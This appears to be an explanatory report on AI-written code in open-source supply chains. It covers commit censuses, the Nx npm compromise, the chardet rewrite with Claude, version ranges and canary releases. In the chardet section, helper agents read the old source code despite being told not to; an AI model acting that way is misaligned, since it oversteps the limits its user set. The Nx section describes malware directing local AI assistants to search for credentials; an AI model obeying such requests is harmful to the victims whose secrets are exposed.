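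Researchers depend on the same traces. Liu and colleagues could include an AI-written commit in their study only if the tool had left an explicit mark in the account name, email address, author's name or a co-author line. Their results therefore cover only labelled AI code, and unlabelled AI code may be better or worse.

### A census of 180 million repositories

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) made the largest attempt to count the traces. They searched World of Code, an index of more than 180 million repositories, for four kinds of trace in December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They then checked samples totaling 495 items by hand.

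| Trace | Example of an agent | Correct in the April 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits from its own account | OpenHands | 100% of 92 |
| The commit message contains the agent's signature | Replit | 90.5% of 95 |
| The agent's name follows the developer's name | Aider | 86.8% of 38 |
| The project contains a settings file for the agent | Cursor | 92.0% of 50 |

In the last row, "correct" means the settings file was genuine, but a project can have such a file without anyone using the agent. The name search also picked up some people named Claude.

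Each method alone misses many commits. In the October 2025 data, a search for the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28,154 commits. Including commits with its signatures in their messages brought the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many. GitHub Copilot's autonomous agent had 1,127,201 commits. From December 2025 to April 2026, eight agents, not including Copilot's, made 1.77 million labelled commits, half of them by Claude Code. In projects with at least one labelled commit, the AI share of all commits, excluding those by ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March.

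Some of the most popular tools left almost no trace in commits, because they work inside a programmer's editor and the programmer then saves the result under their own name. In December 2024 the census found settings files for Copilot in 92,276 projects, but traces of it in fewer than 0.5% of commits. It found settings files for Cursor, an AI code editor, in 28,909 projects and for Windsurf, a similar editor, in 3,601, but no recognisable commits from either.

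The hand checks show how often a detected trace was real, but not how many AI-written commits the search missed, because checkers can't reliably identify AI-written code in an unlabelled commit. Khosravani and Mockus therefore treat their totals as lower bounds. To get a rough idea of the gap for Claude, they looked at 21,078 projects with a Claude settings file. Of these, 63.6% also had commits with Claude's signature. In the rest, people may have used Claude without leaving a trace or may not have used it at all.

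OpenAI's Codex appeared in only 843 commits in the census, although an independent count found that it had opened 814,522 pull requests. Claude Code had 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how people use the tools. Codex works on remote computers and delivers its changes as pull requests, and squash merges then remove its name. Claude Code mostly commits directly. Over the same period, the count of pull requests missed 79% of the repositories in which the census found Claude Code.

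This limits what anyone can conclude from studies of approval that start with pull requests, including Chung and Hassan's count of who carried out the merges. These studies describe Codex users far better than Claude Code users, and a change committed directly to the main code may have had no separate approval to study.

### Proposals for a fuller record

Khosravani and Mockus call for a standard line on AI authorship in every commit, modelled on "Signed-off-by". Other proposals would record much more. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from Cursor, whose editor left no commits to find, labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or of unknown origin. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. Line numbers shift as people edit a file, so each record applies to only one version. To find out who wrote a line in the current version, a programmer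 looks up the commit that last changed it and then the record for that commit. A digital fingerprint of the text can help programmers trace code that someone has moved.

Git AI, a free tool, has coding agents report which lines they wrote as they work. Its developers reject attempts to guess afterwards, from how code looks, whether a machine wrote it. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes keeping a record of the agent's whole session along with the list of files it produced. An investigator could then see what the programmer had asked for as well as what the agent produced.

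All of these depend on the tool or the programmer to make the record, so someone who copies code out of a chat window can still leave no trace. *Agent Trace* does not specify where the records should be stored, so nothing in it puts them into a package. It also does not specify how tools should treat the records when a project merges or rearranges its commits, which is when Codex's name gets lost.

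For users, the clearest use of an AI label is in tracing a known fault, much as a car maker uses serial numbers to recall one batch of brakes. A record of the model and version would be much more useful for this than the word "AI" alone. The label doesn't measure quality, and *Agent Trace* explicitly leaves quality out. After a year of editing by people and agents, much of a project might also count as mixed.

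### The Nx compromise

In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of the build tool Nx by exploiting a flaw in a workflow in its pipeline. An AI had apparently written the workflow, but the attackers found the flaw, stole the publishing token and wrote the malware themselves. Nx has about six million installs a week, according to *S1ngularity*, the project's post-mortem (Strumpflohner, 2025).

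The timeline in the project's advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces in full, shows that the team merged a pull request at 4:31 pm US Eastern time on 21 August. It added a workflow for checking the titles of other pull requests. Houwing and another engineer's account, *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, both cite the mark on the pull request, "Generated with Claude Code". The mark does not show how much a person changed before the merge, and Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) calls the attribution to AI an estimate. The project's accounts do not discuss who or what wrote the workflow.

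Anyone can open a pull request on a public project and choose its title. The new workflow handled titles unsafely, so a stranger could hide commands in one and the workflow would run them with the project's own permissions. Nx required the owners of the affected code to approve every pull request, so someone evidently approved the one that added this workflow. Houwing concludes that nobody involved knew of the danger, although GitHub's documentation warns about the setting that caused it.

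At 10:48 that evening, somebody wrote on X that outsiders could exploit the workflow. The team saw the post the next afternoon and reverted the main code at 3:45 pm, less than a day after the merge. They believed this had fixed the vulnerability. But a project usually keeps several *branches*, parallel copies of its code, and some outdated ones still contained the workflow. GitHub runs this kind of workflow from the branch that a pull request targets, so an attacker could still exploit it by opening a pull request against one of those outdated branches.

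On 24 August an attacker did so. The commands ran with wide permissions because the repository still had an old default setting, which GitHub had tightened in February 2023 only for new repositories. The attacker used those permissions to run an altered version of the separate publishing workflow that sent out the npm token. The main branch's protection against unapproved changes worked, but it didn't stop the attack because the attacker never needed to change the main code.

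The first malicious versions appeared on npm at 6:32 pm on 26 August, and eight malicious versions of the main package were up within about two hours. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30. A team member noticed at 9:58, and npm removed the versions at 10:44, a little over four hours after the first appeared. Snyk gives five hours and twenty minutes, which matches the time until the publishing tokens stopped working. Two smaller packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning.

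The malware ran as soon as someone installed the package. It searched the computer for passwords, tokens and other credentials, and posted what it found in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also tried to use AI assistants on the computer to search for useful files. Some victims had never used Nx in a project, but had an Nx extension in their code editor. Whenever they opened the editor, the extension fetched the newest version of the package to check its version number.

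*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public, and over 2,000 distinct secrets that investigators verified. The AI search was the least successful part of the malware. It got data out in fewer than a quarter of cases, partly because Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The stolen GitHub tokens did more damage. Attackers used them to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, and a few days later exposed more than 500 from a single organisation. According to Datadog Security Labs, tokens that victims had not replaced also helped start Shai-Hulud, a self-copying attack on npm packages, three weeks after the Nx compromise.

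Users raised the alarm, and provenance attestations helped the Nx team diagnose the attack. Recent genuine versions of Nx had attestations and the malicious ones did not, so the team knew that the malicious packages had not come from its own pipeline. According to Strumpflohner, the team shut down all publishing workflows and worked backwards from the stolen token to find out how the attack had worked. The missing attestations did not protect anyone who installed the packages, because npm installs packages with or without them.

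A better authorship record would not have protected them either. The malicious packages could do harm without containing any of the AI-written workflow, so labeling every AI-written line in them would have given no warning. The mark on the pull request later helped people trying to understand what had happened.

It is impossible to say whether a human author would have avoided the flaw. Attackers had used a similar weakness against Ultralytics, a Python package, in December 2024, and the documentation warns about the setting because people make this mistake. AI may still have made a difference, because a programmer who looks up the setting to write the workflow is likely to see the warning beside it, while one who asks an agent for a finished file has no reason to look it up.

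Strumpflohner instead sees the critical mistake in a set-up that let anyone who got into the repository publish to npm. The team has since stopped using the stored token. npm now accepts Nx packages only from the project's publishing workflow, which proves its identity with a short-lived credential. A person must also approve each release with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Soon afterwards, GitHub Security Lab found the flawed workflow on two more branches after the team thought it had cleaned them all, but judged that the danger was limited because publishing now required the second factor.

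Attackers have since abused short-lived credentials too. In May 2026 they published 84 malicious packages under the TanStack name, which belongs to a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind the specification that npm uses for provenance, they planted code in stored files that the genuine release workflow later reused. When that workflow ran, the planted code took its credential and published directly to npm. The packages carried attestations that named the right repository and workflow. A manual approval like the one at Nx might have delayed the attack, but the planted code could have waited until a maintainer approved the next genuine release.

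## How a new version reaches projects that depend on it

When someone publishes a new version of a package, the registry adds it to its list of versions. Other projects get the new version only when their tools check the list and install it. How soon that happens depends mostly on settings that people chose before the version existed. These settings don't depend on who wrote the code, so an AI's change spreads the same way a person's would.

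### Version ranges and lockfiles

Suppose the camera library publishes version 2.4.0 with the undefined name. The parcel-measuring firm keeps a *manifest*, a file that lists the packages its software needs. Each entry can include a *version range*, a rule for which versions the firm accepts. A programmer or an agent wrote that range when the firm adopted the library, before 2.4.0 existed.

Most ranges rely on *semantic versioning*, a convention that gives each of the three parts of a version number a meaning. The publisher raises the last part for a bug fix, the middle part for a new feature that should leave existing uses working, and the first part for a change that may break programs built on the package. In npm, the range ^2.3.1 accepts everything from 2.3.1 up to, but not including, 3.0.0, while ~2.3.1 stops before 2.4.0. npm writes the ^ form by default when someone adds a package.

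The publisher chooses the version number, and the registry doesn't check whether it is right. The number therefore protects dependents only from breakage that the publisher knows about. The maintainer of the camera library thinks her change is a harmless improvement, so she numbers it as a minor or patch release, which the range ^2.3.1 accepts.

A program called a resolver then works out what to install, without human input. It reads the firm's manifest, then the manifests of the packages listed there, and continues until it has the whole set. For each package, it normally takes the newest version that fits every range. Python's installer, pip, needs a single version of each package that fits them all, so a strict limit in one package can keep a whole project on an older version. npm can install two versions of a package side by side. Java developers who use Maven usually name one exact version,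 so a new release changes nothing until somebody edits the file.

Many projects record the exact versions they installed in a *lockfile*, and later installations use those same versions. A new version, such as 2.4.0, is then not installed until someone updates the lockfile. People often update every dependency with a single command, which can change hundreds of lines of version numbers and checksums that GitHub hides by default.

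A lockfile generally protects only the project that keeps it. When the courier company installs the measuring software as a package, its tools ignore the measuring firm's lockfile and choose versions from the allowed ranges. The measuring firm could still run 2.3.1 and see no problem while its customer runs 2.4.0.

### Update bots and agents

Many projects use a bot to update their dependencies. GitHub's bot, Dependabot, looks for new versions in the registry and opens a pull request that changes the version number. It usually includes the release notes and links to the changes, and the project's tests run on the pull request. Before approving the update, a maintainer normally looks at the version number, the notes and the test results. The new code is in the dependency's own repository, so the maintainer has to leave the pull request to read it.

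Bots can also put many updates into one pull request. The *chardet* page on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, lists 140 Dependabot pull requests for chardet, a Python library that guesses a text file's character encoding. One of them combines chardet's update from 7.4.1 to 7.4.3 with 46 other updates. Reading the code behind all 47 could take days, so a reviewer will probably rely on the tests.

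Some projects merge such updates automatically if the tests pass, often only for small version changes and sometimes after a waiting period. In those cases, the last human decision was to adopt that rule. If the measuring firm's tests don't include unplugging a camera, the faulty library will pass them, just as it passed its own tests.

Coding agents can also change dependencies while doing other work. An agent that needs a newer function may raise a version number, and the pull request's reviewer sees that line among many others. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found that only 345 of 26,760 pull requests (1.3%) added new packages. Those pull requests added 2,128 dependencies in total, largely because a few set up entire new projects. Of these additions, 75.0% specified a version (82.5% in Python and 46.9% in C#).

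This is better than earlier work on chatbots would suggest. That work found that only about 9% of exchanges about libraries mentioned a version, though the two figures are not directly comparable. But Twist and Zhang counted any stated limit as specifying a version, including a minimum that allows every later release. They also studied the addition of dependencies, while most changes to a dependency over its life are updates.

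### From reach to exposure

The *reach* of the camera library is the number of packages in the registry that depend on it, directly or through other packages. Reach is an upper limit on how many packages a change to the library could affect through these dependencies, and for a popular package it can be very large. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found npm packages that each influenced more than 100,000 others. It also found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

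Far fewer projects are actually exposed to any one fault. Let D be the number of dependents and a the share whose ranges admit the new version. Of those, let u be the share that have updated to it, and of those that have updated, let c be the share whose programs call the changed code. The number exposed is

E = D × a × u × c.

Suppose a library has 10,000 dependents. If 60% of them allow the new version, 6,000 could receive the change. If half of those have updated, 3,000 have it, and if 10% of those call the changed function, 300 can run it. In this hypothetical example, counting all dependents would overstate the number that can run the change by a factor of more than 30.

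Each share applies only to the projects left after the previous step, so multiplying averages from separate studies gives a rough guess at best. For instance, busy projects may update sooner and also use more of the library. Timing also matters, because a lockfile delays an update but does not rule it out. If the maintainer withdraws the faulty version when only 10% of the eligible projects have updated, the same library exposes 60 dependents instead of 300.

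Some faults can cause harm even if a project never calls the faulty code. The malicious Nx packages ran as soon as someone installed them, which makes c equal to 1, so 3,000 dependents would be exposed in the example. The number of dependents also doesn't show how many people are affected, since one of the 300 might be an abandoned experiment and another a program with ten million users.

The version range for a transitive dependency is set by the software that uses it directly. The courier has no rule about the camera library, so the measuring software's range determines whether 2.4.0 can be installed. If that range excludes it, the courier has to wait for the measuring firm to publish a new release. The measuring firm's decision then protects the courier from the fault, but a repair would be kept out in the same way.

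### Measured values

Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM*, reconstructed which versions npm would have installed at different times. When developers used version numbers and ranges correctly, security patches and other critical updates reached downstream packages quickly in about 90% of cases. A faulty update with an ordinary version number would presumably spread just as easily. These findings apply to fresh installations, and projects with lockfiles receive updates later.

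In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, Kula, German and colleagues (2018) found that 81.5% of more than 4,600 GitHub projects had outdated dependencies. Update bots have become common since then, so that share may well be lower now.

Checking which code a program calls gives the largest reduction in the number of projects that appear affected. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) did this for about three million Java packages in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation in the Maven Ecosystem*. About a third of the packages appeared vulnerable when the researchers counted every transitive dependency with a known security flaw, but they found a chain of function calls to the flawed code in fewer than 1% of packages.

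On these figures, c would be about 3% or less, well below the 10% in the example. Such maps can miss calls that a program sets up only while running, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. Known security flaws may also occur in less-used code than ordinary changes do. Hejderup, Beller and colleagues (2022) found in *Präzi* that packages in the Rust language's registry call only 40% of the dependencies they install. That is a looser test, since a program can call a library without using the part that changed.

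### What AI systems themselves depend on

The companies that build AI also install other people's packages. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) put together a typical set of 48 open-source projects for collecting data, training models and running them. A language model suggested candidates, and they kept those with documented production use. The 48 projects declare 4,664 packages, and the total is 11,508 with transitive dependencies included.

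The chosen projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and their dependencies add another 309 million, or nearly four for every line in the projects themselves. The true total is higher, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components, and a lot of this software uses those languages.

These totals count the code developers install, and any one AI system probably runs only a small part of it. But all of it matters for attacks that begin during installation or the build. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. Early in 2026, a compromised dependency in its build pipeline let attackers publish a release that stole cloud passwords and keys. More than 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to shared infrastructure, such as monitoring tools, that ordinary companies also use. An agent's contribution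 to one of those tools could therefore reach the systems that train or run later models.

### The chardet rewrite

Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding is the table that matches those numbers to characters. Chardet guesses a text's encoding when nobody has recorded it. A wrong guess can turn accented letters into gibberish or stop a program that tries to read the file. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained the library in his spare time since 2012, says it is downloaded over 130 million times a month.

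Blanchard replaced chardet's old code because its design had become slow and its licence, the LGPL, had kept it out of Python's standard library. The LGPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. Blanchard wrote a list of requirements on his phone, started an empty repository on 25 February 2026, and had Claude write the code. The rewrite took five days, and he thinks it would have taken months by hand.

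He required the new version to keep the name chardet, because he meant it to replace the old library. It also kept the old public functions. Keeping the name was perhaps the decision that most affected how the code spread. A library with a new name starts with no dependents, and each project has to choose it. Version 7.0.0, released on 2 March, already had all of chardet's dependents, and any project whose version range had no upper limit could receive it at the next fresh installation.

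Blanchard set the design of the new package and, by his own account, reviewed and tested every part of it. The package has about 4,000 lines of Python, which one person can read in five days. But much of its behaviour comes from statistical tables with about 21 million entries, which nobody can check by reading, so he relied on tests for those. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), version 7.0.0 identified 96.8% of 2,179 test files correctly, 2.3 percentage points more than the previous version, and ran 41 times as fast.

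Users soon supplied files that the tests had not covered. Python projects list their dependencies in requirements files, and some entries contain a plus sign followed by a long code that identifies a commit. UTF-7, an old encoding for email, also uses a plus sign to introduce special characters. Chardet took such requirements files for UTF-7, and this broke tools like tox, which runs tests for Python projects. NewReleases' *pypi chardet 7.0.1* credits one outside user with both reporting the fault and fixing it. The repair came out two days after the rewrite, and others followed:

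| Version | Date in 2026 | Examples of faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0.1 | 4 March | Requirements files with commit codes taken for UTF-7 |
| 7.1.0 | 11 March | Plain text containing "++" taken for UTF-7; a half-second delay at first use; changed encoding names that the documentation had not mentioned |
| 7.4.2 | 12 April | A crash on about 2% of all possible two-byte inputs |
| 7.5.0 | 5 August | A Chinese sample taken for Arabic once its last byte was missing |
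| 7.6.0 | 14 August | Some tables of plain text taken for UTF-7 |

Later 7.x releases, rather than the rewrite itself, may have introduced some of these faults. The confusion with UTF-7 came back twice after the first repair, each time with a slightly different kind of text. Blanchard also acknowledges that the work on compatibility with the old version had bugs that took weeks to fix.

Any complete rewrite loses some of the small fixes that old code has collected over the years, so not all of these problems are due to Claude. Chardet 3.0.0, written by hand in 2017, needed a crash fix on the day of its release and another fix the next day. In the project's own tests, Claude's version guesses correctly more often than the one it replaced, so many users will have benefited from it.

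AI changed the pace of releases. Chardet had no release between August 2023 and February 2026. Version 6.0.0 came out on 22 February, 7.0.0 followed eight days later, and five more releases came out by 26 March. Projects that depend on chardet had gone two and a half years without having to decide whether to adopt a new version. Now they had to decide every few days or leave it to their settings.

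The public record of Claude's part also changed. The changelog for chardet 7.1.0, on 11 March, listed no names in its entries for the rewrite and the two releases after it. The 7.3.0 changelog, on 24 March, included names and attributed the rewrite to Blanchard alone. Two days later, the 7.4.0 changelog had "via Claude" beside his name on the rewrite and many other entries, including old ones. The changelog now has a note at the top that he "reviewed all output, and takes responsibility for the result".

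For more than three weeks, a developer who read the changelog before upgrading would not have learned from it that an AI had written the new version. The library's PyPI page now mentions the rewrite with Claude in its project history, which is more than most packages disclose. However, installers like pip do not show the page's description, and resolvers do not use it.

### How chardet's dependents reacted

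The rewrite changed chardet's licence from the LGPL to the much looser MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original chardet in 2006, objected that Blanchard had no right to do this. Pilgrim argued that the maintainers knew the old code far too well for a rewrite to count as independent (Corbet 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). Corbet thought the same program under a new name would have drawn far less criticism.

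Blanchard published a detailed account of what Claude had seen. He had told it not to look at the old code, and on the first day he refused a helper agent's requests to search his copy of it. Two days later, other helper agents fetched and read an entire 567-line old source file, though he hadn't asked them to. The new program's encoding detection code was already complete by then. A plagiarism detection tool measured an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0.

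The dispute disrupted one group of dependents more than the bugs did. Cookiecutter, a tool that creates new software projects from templates, used a small library called binaryornot to tell text files from other files, and binaryornot used chardet but accepted only versions below 7. In *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, the maintainer, Feldroy, describes noticing that Cookiecutter was printing a warning about chardet versions and tracing it to this limit.

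Feldroy could have raised the limit by editing one number, and she was keen to try the new version. But she saw valid arguments on both sides of the licence dispute and did not want her users to worry about it. She tried an alternative library, then replaced chardet with a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests that a machine-learning tool had generated from examples.

That replacement had mistakes of its own. Binaryornot 0.5.0 misclassified some files, and version 0.6.0 added further checks before the decision tree. Feldroy had planned one quick release of Cookiecutter but ended up making four releases across her projects. The version limit had kept Claude's code out, as intended, so no defect in that code caused any of this. The new faults came from the effort to avoid using it.

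By contrast, requests, the widely used library for fetching web pages, can use chardet but prints a warning if the version is outside a range written into its code. That range ended below 6.0.0. McGregor, a developer who packages software for Linux devices, explains in *python3-requests* (2026) that the only real reason for the limit was that no higher version existed when requests 2.32 came out.

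Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, keeps a copy of the history of requests, which shows that a contributor raised the limit to 7 and Blanchard raised it to 8 soon after. He wrote his change with Claude as co-author on 2 March, the day he released the rewrite. NewReleases dates the next release of requests, 2.33.0, to 25 March.

The maintainers of requests could check Blanchard's one-line change at a glance, but not the chardet code it would allow, since most of that code did not exist yet. The new limit covers every version of chardet below 8, including 7.6.0, which came out in August, and the newer version described in CERN's *chardet 7.7.0*.

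Linux distributions, which collect thousands of programs and test them together, were slower to adopt the new version. Beasley (2026), who maintains chardet for Fedora, told the distribution's legal mailing list in March that he could keep version 6.0.0 for "quite a while". Richard Fontana of Red Hat, the company that sponsors Fedora, later wrote on the same list that he had seen nothing persuasive showing that dropping the LGPL was legally improper. But he questioned whether an MIT licence made sense for code that perhaps nobody can hold copyright in, and Blanchard responded by switching to 0BSD, a licence with almost no conditions. Debian's *News for package chardet* lists nothing newer than a January 2025 upload of version 5.2.0, and gives no reason.

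Individual installations moved faster. In a three-month period that ended before August 2026, version 7.4.3 accounted for 39.5% of chardet's downloads from PyPI, or 220.6 million, according to pepy.tech's *chardet* page. Version 5.2.0, from 2023, accounted for 36.9%, and version 3.0.4, which was about nine years old, for 6.5%.

Within five months of the rewrite, one of its releases had become the most downloaded version of chardet, but three versions from before the rewrite still made up about half of all downloads. Downloads don't show how many projects or people use each version, because automated test systems may download the same package many times a day, while a company that installs chardet once and runs it for a year counts once. Still, the figures suggest that version ranges and lockfiles divided chardet's users into two large groups, one that received AI-written code within months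 and one that has received almost none.

### Backports

New code can reach even users who stay on an old version. Distributions often keep a program at one version for years to avoid breaking other software, and copy in only the fixes they need. Copying fixes into an older version is called *backporting*, and it gives a change a second route to users that bypasses version ranges.

The new chardet limit in requests took this route too. The Yocto Project, whose tools build Linux systems for devices such as routers, had chardet 6.0, and its copy of requests printed the warning. McGregor first proposed moving to requests 2.33.1. In May he and Yoann Congal proposed a smaller change for one of Yocto's stable releases, keeping requests 2.32.5 and adding only Blanchard's one-line edit.

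A backport involves more human judgement than most updates. Somebody picks out a change, adapts it to the older code and sends it to reviewers, who see the changed lines instead of a new version number. Here the patch also included the original commit message, with Claude's name in it. A backport like this would therefore carry the authorship record further than an ordinary package does, even though the requests project now asks contributors to delete such attributions.

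The disadvantage is that version numbers become less informative. With the patch in place, Yocto's requests package would still be labelled 2.32.5, although it contained a line that Claude helped write months after that version came out. Anyone counting exposed projects by version would misclassify it. Repairs cause the same problem, since a distribution's package may look old but be safe because someone has already patched it.

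Choosing what to backport is a lot of work in a project the size of the Linux kernel, which maintains several stable versions alongside the newest one. In 2025 Sasha Levin, one of the stable kernel's maintainers, announced a new version of his tool AUTOSEL that uses a language model to read each change and recommend whether to copy it into older kernels. Levin emails the candidates to the developers concerned, who have some time to object and can stop any of them. He normally goes ahead if nobody objects, so a change can go through because the developers who know that code were too busy to review it.

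## Continuous deployment: how a merged change reaches a service's users

A new package version has no effect until somebody's tools install it. Users of much other software don't need to install anything, because the software runs on the operator's machines and they reach it over the internet. Suppose the parcel-measuring firm stops selling a program and offers a web service instead. The courier's counters send pictures of parcels to the firm's servers, which send back the sizes. When the firm changes the program on those servers, the courier gets the new version with its next request.

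### From the merge to the last server

Suppose an agent has rewritten the routine that rounds a parcel's measurements, and an engineer at the firm has merged the change. The firm uses continuous deployment, so the change can reach the service's users without anyone doing anything more.

The pipeline first runs the automated tests on the combined code, since the change may conflict with one that another engineer recently merged. It builds the program once and uses that build in all the later steps. Then it installs the build on a few servers and sends them a small share of the traffic, perhaps 1%. This is called a *canary release*. The other servers keep running the old version and serve as a control group. O'Reilly's *Canarying Releases* likens the method to an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results.

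Monitoring software compares the two groups of servers on measures such as failed requests and response times. If the new version does no worse, the pipeline gradually extends it to all servers. If it does worse, the pipeline restores the previous version, which is called a *rollback*. Many companies also control new code with a *feature flag*, a setting that switches the code on or off without another deployment.

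Engineers use canaries because testing beforehand isn't enough. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains that Google's reliability engineers assume every new release may contain bugs, because some bugs appear only when the code runs in the live service. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the company's automated system, which can extend the release, reverse it or alert a person, depending on the result of the comparison. So the merge may be the last human decision about the change, as it can be when a project publishes its packages automatically.

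AI-written code has given companies another reason to use canaries. CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, its engineers Dauginis and Chen report that they had not seen code quality fall as AI wrote more of the code, which they credited to careful human inspection. They wanted a safeguard that would still work if AI's share of the code kept growing.

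### No version to refuse

The courier could keep an old version of the measuring software with a lockfile or a narrow version range when it installed the software itself, but it can't do this with a web service. Some operators offer numbered versions of their *interface*, the rules for sending requests and reading replies, and a customer can stay on an old one for years. But the operator can still change the code behind it. In the formula for exposure, the share of dependents that allow the new version and the share that have updated both reach 1 when the rollout ends.

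The operator can also withdraw a change from everyone at once. If the new rounding is wrong, the firm restores the old build, and within minutes every courier is back on it, including those who never noticed the error. A package maintainer cannot withdraw copies that people have already installed. Most customers would not have examined the new version anyway, so they lose little by giving up the choice of whether to adopt it, and faults are fixed much faster. They are worse off when a fault causes harm before the operator notices it.

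In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to everyone without a canary. Its software runs on customers' own Windows computers, but CrowdStrike updates it directly. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was routine and meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It went out at 04:09 UTC and crashed the computers that loaded it. By the time CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, it had crashed more than eight million devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. Many of them could not stay running long enough to receive a correction, so somebody had to repair them by hand. The mistake was a human one, and CrowdStrike has since added stages to the deployment of such updates, with checks between them, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel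 File 291* (2024).

### How long a change takes to go live

The best-known figures on delivery times come from DORA, a Google research programme that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. For its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Among other things, it asked how long a change to their main application or service takes to go from commit to live use.

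| Time from commit to live use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 9.4% |
| An hour to a day | 15.0% |
| A day to a week | 31.9% |
| A week to a month | 28.3% |
| One to six months | 13.2% |
| More than six months | 2.0% |

The median time from commit to live use is between a day and a week. The time from merge to live use is usually shorter, because most programmers commit a change before anyone reviews it. For about a quarter of respondents, a change is probably live within a day of a colleague approving it.

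AI has so far sped up the writing of code more than its delivery. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, analysed 22 million runs of its customers' pipelines from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in the company's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), reports that the typical daily number of runs on unmerged work had grown by 40% since the first quarter, but that most teams were not delivering any faster. Much of the extra code seems to be waiting for review and testing.

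### What a canary release can detect

How much a canary can find depends mainly on how many requests it handles. Let λ be the probability that a single request triggers a fault, and let n be the number of requests the canary receives. If the requests are independent, all of them succeed with probability (1 − λ)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − λ)^n.

Suppose the fault strikes one request in a million and the canary handles 10,000 requests. The chance of seeing the fault is about 1%, so the pipeline will almost certainly release the change to everyone. If the service handles 100 million requests a day, about 100 will then fail every day.

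Engineers can also estimate how common a fault could be when the canary has shown no failures. They usually take the highest failure rate λ that would still produce no failures in n trials 5% of the time, so (1 − λ)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − λ) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small λ, ln(1 − λ) is close to −λ, so λ is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation of the 95% upper bound the *rule of three*.

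For a service with 100 million requests a day, the two calculations give these results:

| Requests in the canary | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault | Upper bound on λ after no failures | Daily failures at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in a million | 100 |

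A clean canary of 10,000 requests can thus rule out a fault that breaks one request in a thousand, but not a rarer fault that would still cause tens of thousands of failures a day. A canary with 1% of this service's traffic would have to run for three days to reach three million requests. A team that merges dozens of changes a day can hardly delay each one that long. It has to run shorter canaries, send them more of the traffic, or test several changes together, which makes it harder to tell which change is at fault. AI makes long canaries even less practical where it increases the number of changes.

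The formula also overstates how easily a canary finds faults, because it counts a fault as found if it causes a single failure. Real services always have some failures, for instance when a customer's connection drops. If one request in 10,000 fails this way, a canary of three million requests will show about 300 ordinary failures, with a standard deviation of about 17, so three extra ones will not stand out. For the extra failures to amount to even two standard deviations, the canary would need 400 million requests, or four days of the service's entire traffic. Engineers get around this by sorting failures by type. The undefined name in the camera library would produce an error message that nobody had seen before, so one occurrence could be enough to reveal the fault. Sorting would not reveal a wrong parcel size, because it produces no error message and the monitoring software would count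 the request as a success.

Requests also aren't independent or alike. If the canary's 1% of traffic comes from offices with new cameras, it doesn't show whether the change works for a courier with an old one, however many requests the canary handles. The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*.

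### Faults that wait

Security flaws get through canaries most easily. For example, an agent might write a page that shows couriers their invoices but doesn't check that each invoice belongs to the courier requesting it. Couriers normally open only their own invoices, so the canary records no failures, however long it runs. But a courier who changes the invoice number in the web address can read a competitor's prices every time.

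The formula fails here because λ depends on who uses the page as well as on the code. It is zero while only honest customers use the page and close to one for an attacker who knows about the flaw. Monitoring software records the attacker's requests as normal, since the server finds each invoice and sends it promptly. It can catch an attacker who downloads thousands of invoices in a night, but only after the data has been taken. To find the flaw sooner, somebody has to look for it deliberately, by reading the code or by testing it as an attacker would.

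Ordinary faults can also go unnoticed until particular conditions trigger them. On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes, and many other Microsoft 365 services failed too. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the outage to a July update to Microsoft's gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as email. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, but it contained a fault that made parts of the program block one another under heavy load. The blocking was worse on machines with more processor cores, and the tests had concentrated on machines with fewer.

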